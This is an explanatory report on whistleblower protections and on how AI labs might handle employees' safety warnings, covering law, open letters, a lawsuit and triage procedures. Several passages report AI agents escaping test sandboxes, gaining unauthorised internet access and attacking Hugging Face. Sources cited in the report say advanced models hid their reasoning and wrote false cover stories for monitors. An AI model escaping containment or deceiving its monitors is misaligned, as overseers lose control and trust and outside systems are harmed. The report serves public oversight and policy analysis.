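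The engineer's first concern, about the biology test, fits this definition, but her second may not. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law doesn't count the danger as catastrophic if criminals would direct the model's attacks themselves, however much damage they could do. She has a stronger claim to protection if the company's framework requires a valid network test before a full release, because she can then report a violation of the framework. She can show that violation from two documents, without predicting any deaths.

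SB 53 doesn't specify how likely a danger must be to count as substantial, so an employee who estimates the likelihood at 22 percent can't be sure that the law protects her. The Institute for Law & AI expects this uncertainty to deter some people from reporting. It also points out that "covered employee" might mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide which. Contractors probably get no protection, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

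Protection also depends on who receives the report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. If the engineer sends a memo to the Attorney General and a copy to a newspaper, the law clearly covers only the first. Employees can report violations of law to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives companies' incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient for reports of dangers that don't break the law. None of these outside recipients has to promise anonymity or confidentiality.

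If a company punishes an employee who reported a concern, SB 53 makes it easier for her to win a lawsuit. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had never reported. This would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, where outsiders can't tell whether the company would have dismissed someone less outspoken for the same conduct. The three researchers would first have to show that what they said counted as a protected disclosure.

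A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. An employee who wins can recover her lawyer's fees. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit that the employee has to be willing to bring.

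### What European and securities laws add

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which predates the AI Act, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. According to Kodama and Chen, this protection is enforceable from August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. It would cover an engineer in Dublin but generally not her colleague in San Francisco. The European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, takes reports through an online tool.

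The directive is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and it protects relatives who might suffer because of the report. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she may go straight to an authority. If she shows that she reported and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another, justified reason.

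It also protects some public disclosures. A whistleblower can go public if she has told an authority and it has taken no appropriate action, generally within three months. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with the breach. The company has already opened the network features to everyone. If one of the engineer's colleagues in Dublin didn't want to wait three months, she would have to rely on one of these exceptions.

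Because Article 87 covers breaches of the AI Act, someone who reports a danger that doesn't breach the Act may be unprotected. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about a systemic risk and has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The code's list of such risks includes attacks on computer networks, with or without a human in charge, and harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. But companies make this promise to regulators, so an employee may not be able to sue over it.

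In the United States, securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors, as a lab might by telling them that a model passed a safety test the lab knew was faulty. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects employees once they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can get her job back with double back pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff of listed companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. That should now include Anthropic's staff, since the company has gone public. The SEC also forbids companies, listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it.

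Securities law applies to what a lab tells investors, regardless of how dangerous its model is. The Legal 500 describes two settled cases in which the SEC charged investment advisers with misstating how they used AI. A lab that told investors the truth about a dangerous model would not have broken the rules against such misstatements, so an employee who reported the model to the SEC would have no claim under them.

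### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors across the country who report a violation of federal law, a lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger". The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It lists members of Congress among the permitted recipients of reports but doesn't mention journalists or the public.

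Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. If she won, she would be entitled to her old job, twice her lost pay and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract, including one like OpenAI's old exit agreement, could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill offers no rewards for reporting.

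Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has five co-sponsors from both parties and went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, so employees can't rely on it yet.

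| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee in California | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| SB 53 | Staff in California responsible for critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General and federal authorities |
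| EU directive and Article 87 | Workers, contractors and some others under EU law | A breach of the AI Act | National authorities, the AI Office and, in some cases, the public |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees anywhere in the United States | A violation of securities law | The SEC |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Employees and contractors anywhere in the United States | A violation of federal law, a security lapse or an unaddressed danger | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

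### Dangers that break no law

Several American laws have long protected people who report a danger that breaks no rule. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a state policy paper, cite three. The laws protect federal civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, railway workers who report a hazardous condition, and, in Illinois, employees in general who report such dangers in good faith.

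The state's draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful dangers only if the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would give companies a reason to write weaker policies, because employees of a company that promised nothing would have no protection for such reports. SB 53 carries a milder form of this risk. It makes a developer's framework binding, so by promising less, a company can reduce what most of its employees may safely report. Only covered employees have the separate protection for reporting catastrophic dangers.

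California law still leaves many warnings unprotected. A danger that might kill 40 people falls below SB 53's threshold, as would a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the user killed eight. A chatbot that might lead hundreds of people to harm themselves in separate incidents also falls below it. A salesperson who learns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law isn't covered either. The federal bill would protect employees in many of these cases, though courts would have to decide when a company had failed to respond "appropriately".

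### How authorities sort tips

Legal protection helps little unless someone competent reads the report. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that refers calls to whichever agency seems suitable. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change anything. Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure state office for AI disclosures, with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on them. They feared that important information might go unused without one.

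The number of serious problems an agency finds can depend heavily on who reads its tips first. In an invented example, an agency gets 600 tips a year, 30 of them about serious problems, and can investigate about 58. If it chose tips at random, it would find about 3 of the serious problems. A specialist who passed on 80 percent of the serious tips and 6 percent of the others would also send investigators about 58 cases, including 24 of the 30 serious ones. A reader who couldn't follow a test log might pass on 40 percent of the serious tips and 8 percent of the others. Investigators would then have about the same workload but find only 12 of the serious problems.

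The engineer can make her tip easier to sort by naming the test, the release date, the sentence in the framework, and the job titles of two people who could confirm her account. She shouldn't copy the company's files without a lawyer's advice, and she may not need to. If she says which folder holds the records, an authority with subpoena power can order the company to hand them over.

Because the SEC pays rewards, it hears from people who want money as well as people who want action. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can claim 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects. Staff forward specific, credible tips and set aside the rest. Since 2020 the SEC has been able to permanently bar a person from awards after three or more applications that are frivolous or have no plausible link to the case. Staff first warn the applicant, who can withdraw the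 application so that it doesn't count toward a ban.

The bar applies only to claims for money, so a barred person can still send the SEC a warning. This is sensible, because someone who honestly reports three suspected dangers that turn out to be harmless has done nothing frivolous, and her fourth report may be important. An AI office that paid no rewards wouldn't need this rule, but it would still get repeated messages. It could file each sender's reports together and have staff read only what was new in each.

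### Open letters and resignations

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. Seven gave their names, and all six who stayed anonymous were from OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, but what they asked for was narrower. They wanted companies to

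- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's vested shares;
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an expert independent body;
- let staff raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets;
- not punish people who share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Readers could check the letter's complaint about confidentiality agreements, because OpenAI's exit terms had just become public, but they couldn't check its forecasts about extinction. A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee made up largely of board members, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy four months after the letter. The company still treats leaking to the media as misconduct, so it has not adopted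 the letter's fourth principle. The EU's rule on public disclosure comes closest to that principle, but it covers only breaches of law.

A petition can show how widely people share a view. When 394 OpenAI employees signed one calling for slower AI development, it became hard to dismiss the concern as the opinion of a few disgruntled employees. But signatures don't provide new evidence about any particular model.

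In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. KJZZ reported that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents contributed to his decision. That attack is well documented, but no document can confirm his forecast. He left before his equity vested, according to NDTV. Giving up that money is good evidence that he believed his warning, but not that the warning is correct.

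His resignation drew lawmakers' attention, though it was one of several events that month. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that by 15 September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, 20 House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The letter put public pressure on Altman but could not compel him to act. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, used the same dismissals to argue against self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he knows such cases but also has a side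 in the debate.

### Whether public warnings are marketing

Sceptics often call such warnings marketing, because a company gains when investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. The charge is more plausible against a chief executive who describes a risk and then sells the model than against employees who criticise their industry or risk their own money. The Right to Warn signatories accused their own industry of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo put almost $2 million in OpenAI shares at risk when he refused to sign the exit agreement, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to profit from raising their value. Staff who keep their shares and praise the power of an unreleased model while warning about it deserve more suspicion.

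The complaint that the warnings are untestable is stronger. The signatories answered that confidentiality agreements stopped them from showing what they knew. That explains why they gave few details about models, but it doesn't excuse a forecast that no event could contradict, because an employee can describe a danger in checkable terms without revealing a secret. For example, an employee could have predicted in 2025 that an agent would escape a test and attack an outside company within two years. The attack on Hugging Face would have proved the prediction right, and two years without such an attack would have counted against it.

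### Anonymous accounts in the press

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer thought their companies' newest models could be safely released. Some sources said that the models had become hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought the executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

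Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. The companies fairly clearly have powerful unreleased models, because one helped produce hundreds of OpenAI's mathematical proofs and unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack. An independent evaluator with access to the test records could check the claim about hidden reasoning, but readers can't. The fear about executives is a prediction of how other people will behave, and the best evidence will be what the companies release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to training delays that the company had accepted on a recent model to allow for more security.

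Two dozen sources are much better than one, but their number is weak evidence of how common the view is. The article describes them as familiar with the internal debates, so some may not be employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist than people who think things are going well. If ten of the sources had read the same alarming test report, they would all be repeating the same evidence.

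Insiders now commonly raise AI concerns anonymously through journalists. AIWI collected sixteen such cases between March 2025 and February 2026, including six at OpenAI and five at xAI. In one case, OpenAI staff said that the time for safety-testing the main models had fallen from months to days and that testers had examined earlier versions than the ones released. A company could refute such a claim by publishing the test dates and model versions.

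In another of the sixteen cases, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to employees' messages, emails and documents, then used it to compare leaked news stories with internal files and work out who had seen the information. An employee who trusts a journalist may still be identified if the story includes a phrase that only a few people had read. AIWI relied on published reports and didn't ask the companies for their side.

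### Employees' words in California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper containment, misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

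The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees, unnamed in that passage, as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state uses this general forecast to argue that the matter is urgent, but it doesn't help to establish what OpenAI's managers knew in July. No court has tested the forecast or the state's allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that the party has not yet proved and may not know first-hand.

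OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. These statements are some evidence that the old controls were inadequate, but they don't show that anyone knew this beforehand.

Testimony about particular events would help a court more. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is much worse than missing it, and an employee who saw an alert and what her manager did with it could say which happened. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Its investigators already have an open case with lawyers assigned to it, so an employee's report is less likely to go unread for lack of time.

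The state brought the case under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to all companies. If the court accepts the nuisance claim, the Attorney General will be able to act on some AI dangers that don't violate any AI-specific rule, and tips about those dangers will become more useful.

### Six people who gave their names

AIWI has also published the stories of six people who spoke out under their own names at AI and other technology companies.

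| Person and company | Concern | What AIWI reports followed |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | AI risks and exit agreements that barred criticism | Public scrutiny of the agreements, and bills that address his concerns |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Documents showing the company hid harm from its products | Online safety laws in the EU and the UK |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | The end of the project |
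| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | A recall of 2 million vehicles and federal investigations |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexual pictures | New safety features, with the product still on sale |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Blocked publication of research on AI's risks | A congressional inquiry and changes to Google's AI ethics work |

All six tried internal channels first, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. The personal outcomes varied more. Three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies accountable, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000, but has not found work since. Kokotajlo risked shares that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

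An employee who judged her own chances by these stories would be too optimistic. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, including the sixteen anonymous ones. It worked from public sources, and cases that change something leave more public traces. Suppose 1,000 people speak out and 100 of them bring about a change. If 60 percent of the successes become well known but only 2 percent of the other cases do, the public will hear of 60 successes and 18 failures. About 77 percent of the well-known cases will be successes, although the true success rate is 10 percent.

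Even an unbiased sample of six disclosures would leave a lot of doubt. If three-quarters of all such disclosures led to a change, all six in a random sample would do so about 18 percent of the time. It is also hard to say what caused each change. AIWI writes in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, and in another that the direct link is unknown. Tesla might have recalled its vehicles without Krupski's reports, since regulators can draw on crash data and other complaints.

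The cases also differ from the engineer's. Haugen had documents about harm that had already occurred, and Poulson was objecting to a project whose existence Google could confirm or deny. Only Kokotajlo worked for a company whose main business is frontier AI, and the part of his warning that led to change soonest concerned a contract anyone could read. The engineer would do well to lead with her equivalent, the written promise to rerun the test by 11 June.

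## Receiving a warning and judging whether the system works

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. New York Times reporters saw the messages and described them in an article on 29 September, which The Straits Times also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

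In the full article, as printed by DT Next, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He recognised "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The article contains no denial that the executives received the emails or answered as described. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

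### What hindsight can show

The executives' reply was poor regardless of what happened in July, because it gave a reason to hurry but didn't address whether the monitoring was adequate. If they had checked the monitoring, found it adequate and said so, their decision would have been reasonable even if the agents had later escaped.

OpenAI later reviewed its records, in September, and found cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time. Some of these may have happened after the emails, but they are the kind of failure the employees had warned about. They support the employees more directly than the attack does, because an agent can escape from a badly built test environment even if someone is watching it.

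It's impossible to tell in hindsight how likely a disaster looked when the emails arrived. Journalists looked for warnings after the attack, and they would hardly have reported a warning about something that never went wrong. There were certainly other warnings. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated report, cites five people who say that staff had complained to leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Many complaints were about spies, because anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects. Three people also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers test models. OpenAI says it now does. The sandbox problem stands out today because agents later escaped from a sandbox, but an executive in the spring would have seen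 it as one weakness among several.

Nobody has published the number of warnings, but we can ask how many it would take to justify ignoring them. Suppose that acting on each one would have cost $200,000 and that acting on the right one would have averted a $50 million loss. Acting on all of them would then have paid off as long as at least one in 250 was right. Executives should therefore have acted on every warning if there were 40, but if there were 1,000, they would have needed a cheap way to sort them first.

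OpenAI also seems to have handled outsiders' warnings unevenly. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised. If Wardle is right, the speed of the response depended partly on whom he knew.

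### A procedure for handling warnings

A company should log every warning on the day it arrives, including those employees raise in conversation. A board member can then use the log to count the warnings executives rejected, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for the months before July 2026.

The recipient of a warning should judge the claim before learning who made it. A colleague can remove the reporter's name and pass on the evidence. The recipient writes down how likely the claim is to be true, then looks at the reporter's record and adjusts the estimate. A record of false alarms is evidence, but recipients can easily count it twice, first by reading the message sceptically and then by lowering their estimate. In a small team the recipient may guess the name anyway, but this matters less if someone can check the claim directly.

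Whoever checks the claim shouldn't report to the head of the launch or earn a bonus that depends on the launch date. An independent checker will usually know less about the test, so they should question both the employee who raised the concern and a specialist who thinks the test is sound.

The deadline for deciding on a warning has to fall before the launch, and the company should settle in advance what happens if no one decides by then. If the launch goes ahead by default, a reluctant reviewer can defeat a warning by doing nothing, but if it stops by default, a slow reviewer can block a sound product. A reasonable compromise is to let the launch proceed after a missed deadline only if an executive senior to the warning's first recipient signs off on it.

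The recipient should record the reason for the decision, including the estimated probability that the warning is right and the threshold for acting. These notes protect the recipient too. An executive who correctly turns down 100 warnings, each with a 1 percent chance of being right, should expect one of them to come true, and without notes that decision will look like negligence. The company will also find it hard to show that it acted reasonably without notes, which is a reason to keep them even if its lawyers object that a court could read them.

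The reporter should then hear what the reviewer checked, what they found and what the company decided. This may help her catch a mistake, such as the reviewer opening the wrong version of the log, and it gives her less reason to send the warning again.

Finally, a reporter whose warning is rejected should have one appeal, heard by someone who took no part in the first decision. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 20 percent of correct warnings, and the person who hears the appeal makes independent mistakes at the same rate. If every rejected reporter appeals, the share of correct warnings lost falls from 20 to 4 percent. A second appeal would save only about 3 percentage points more and add another delay. New evidence should open a new case, even after a failed appeal.

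This is how the company could have recorded the engineer's warning about the network test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Monday 17 May |
| Claim | The test gave the model out-of-date tools, which may have lowered its score |
| Chance of a real problem, before seeing the name | 36% |
| Chance after seeing the reporter's record | 22% |
| Reviewer | An engineer from another product group |
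| Decision | Limit the features to 200 vetted customers until a rerun |
| Reason | With so few customers, a missed problem would be only twice as bad as a needless delay |
| Deadline for the rerun | Friday 11 June |
| Events that reopen the case | A missed deadline, new evidence or a wider release |
| Reply to the reporter | Tuesday 18 May |

The list of events that reopen the case would have mattered most here, because someone would have had to decide again when the product team planned to offer the features to everyone, whether or not the engineer noticed the plan.

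### Sorting 40 warnings with too few investigators

Suppose a lab receives 40 warnings in a quarter and has two investigators, who can each spend 30 days on them. For each warning, the lab estimates the chance that it is right, the loss that a fix would avert, and the number of days a check would take. The expected saving per day is

chance × loss averted / days to check.

With invented figures, and assuming that a check always finds the truth in time, the warnings fall into five groups.

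| Subject | Warnings | Chance each is right | Loss averted if right | Days to check each | Expected saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests | 2 | 5% | $2 billion | 15 | $6.7 million |
| Monitoring of agents | 6 | 20% | $100 million | 4 | $5 million |
| Theft of a model | 5 | 2% | $1 billion | 20 | $1 million |
| Errors in a product | 12 | 50% | $2 million | 2 | $0.5 million |
| Gaps in records | 15 | 10% | $1 million | 1 | $0.1 million |

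The investigators should start with the weapons tests and the monitoring, which take 54 days. A theft check doesn't fit into the remaining six days, so they should check three product errors instead, for a total expected saving of $323 million. Taking the most likely warnings first would use all 60 days without reaching the weapons tests and save about $133 million. Taking the most serious first would save only about $261 million, because one slow theft check would displace four monitoring checks.

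The ranking only determines which warnings to check first. Checking the rest would take another 133 days. At $2,000 a day for an investigator, this would cost $266,000, against an expected saving of about $110 million. This lab should hire more investigators, and it can restrict access to the models it is worried about until they arrive.

The estimates may be badly wrong. If a theft warning has a 0.1 percent chance of being right instead of 2 percent, the theft checks drop from third place to last, so it is worth spending an hour narrowing down that number before ranking the warning. Investigators should also look for warnings that share a cause. If all six monitoring warnings describe one fault, a single four-day check would settle them and free 20 days, enough for a theft check. A warning about this Friday's launch should come before an equally valuable one about a launch next quarter.

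The lab could use the last six days to check six record gaps chosen at random instead of three product errors. This would give up about $2.4 million in expected savings, but it would test whether the warnings at the bottom of the list are as harmless as the lab assumes. If the sorting is wrong, nobody would otherwise find out until one of those warnings came true.

### Who has to prove what

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait until the seals were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch,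 killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. The estimate in the log is a 22 percent chance that the network test is hiding a real problem. That is too low for the engineer to show that a problem is more likely than not, and too high for the launch team to show that the chance is below 1 percent. Whenever the estimate is between 1 and 50 percent, the side with the burden loses. The threshold for a full release is 1 percent, so the burden should be on the launch team.

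Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every respect, so requiring that proof would block every launch. A company can instead require the launch team to prove only the claims in its safety framework, such as a score below 80 on a valid biology test. The engineer would need only a good reason to doubt that the test was valid, such as the 70 answers that were cut off, and the launch team would then have to fix the test or show that the fault made no difference.

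The commission also found that the engineers and managers had used their data poorly. When discussing temperature, they had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and because one of those had been warm, the pattern looked weak. Across all 24 earlier flights with usable data, the seals showed heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Recipients of a warning should therefore also ask about cases where nothing went wrong. If an engineer reports that three models with truncated tests later failed a rerun, the head of safety needs to know how many other models with truncated tests passed one.

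### What aviation and nuclear regulation offer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason to distrust it, since the FAA could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. Specialists at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report, remove the details that identify the sender, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and publish many of the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it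 to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

AI labs have a problem similar to the one that killed the TWA passengers. According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. With a shared reporting system, every lab could learn of the first such escape. It would also protect reporters better, because a report could have come from any of thousands of people across the industry rather than one of three on a small team. But labs may refuse to describe security flaws that rivals or attackers could use. NASA's system also has no power to stop a flight, so under a similar system, an engineer worried about a Friday launch would still need someone inside her company to act.

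At the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, an employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical matter can file a "differing professional opinion" and get a written decision. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel interviews the employee and writes a report, the manager decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. In 2013 Michael Peck, an NRC inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used this procedure to argue that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014.

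Peck lost, but he got a panel and written reasons, so his loss doesn't show that the procedure failed. A lab couldn't wait that long before a launch, but it could give a panel of three two days to report. The employee who raised the concern could suggest one member, so that managers couldn't choose only people who agreed with them. NRC staff work for a regulator, so their pay doesn't depend on the plant's profits, but a lab would have to find panel members whose pay didn't depend on the launch.

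### What the number of reports shows

AIWI cites Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which linked more internal reports to lower fines and fewer lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch looked at how much information people gave as well as how often they reported, so a company couldn't count as an active user merely by collecting complaints that contained little information.

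In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of their work, the two researchers write that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems, and that a high number indicates management is trying to deal with problems before they lead to lawsuits. The first claim follows from their results, but the second doesn't, because the companies that used their reporting systems more were also typically older and more profitable. The study also can't show whether internal reports prevent rare disasters, because it looks at fines and lawsuits, which mostly follow ordinary misconduct.

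Because frightened staff also send few reports, comparing labs by their number of reports can be misleading. If one lab's staff report 80 percent of 5 serious problems and another's report 10 percent of 20, the second lab receives half as many reports although it has four times as many problems. Yet according to NAVEX's *research whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, many leadership teams had told their compliance officers that the goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees about the system or by making them uncomfortable about using it. The paper also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

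### Whether labs should run like nuclear plants

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned around the start of October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Financial Express, he had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the reports for 12 launches. He therefore knew the company's written safeguards well, and he thought its culture mattered more than any specific rule.

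Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). In an interview, he agreed that it had worked well for chatbots, but said that agents act in the world, so labs now need the redundancy of an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)).

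Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he called for AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields. He also said that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

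OpenAI has acted on this promise. In September it paused training of its most advanced models and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Employees' warnings can therefore stop a launch there. But OpenAI paused training only after a model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, which is the pattern Robinson describes. The release is better evidence for OpenAI because OpenAI cancelled it before the public could use the model. To refute Robinson, OpenAI would need to show that it also slows down before its safeguards fail.

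Iterative deployment makes sense as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. Aviation learned partly this way, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation's rules, like the nuclear industry's, came from disasters that killed thousands. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown, so a lab might not be able to learn from it. People who think the next failure will be no worse than the attack on Hugging Face have less reason to accept the drawbacks of his proposal.

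Redundancy also works less well when one cause can defeat every layer. If three safeguards each fail once in ten attempts and their failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance that something disables all of them together, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1 percent, some 21 times as high. Challenger's booster joints had a second O-ring in case the first failed, but the cold stiffened both. An AI agent may be a harder problem, because it can search for a weakness that the safeguards share. Robinson acknowledged something similar when he asked what would happen if models became better at escaping sandboxes than people were at building them. Nuclear engineers can teach labs to stop one person's mistake from releasing an agent, but their experience doesn't cover containing a system that tries to escape.

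Competition is another obstacle. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought the pace inside the company made this next to impossible. If both are right, a lab is unlikely to adopt a nuclear plant's safety practices unless its rivals have to do the same.

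### Measures an outsider could request

A board member, auditor or regulator can't observe a company's culture directly, but they can ask for figures that depend on it. A company that knows which figure matters to them can improve that figure without improving safety.

| Measure | How a company could game it | What to request as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Count routine software faults as safety reports | A random sample of the reports |
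| Median time to a decision | Close hard cases early or leave them open for years | The age of every open case and the number reopened |
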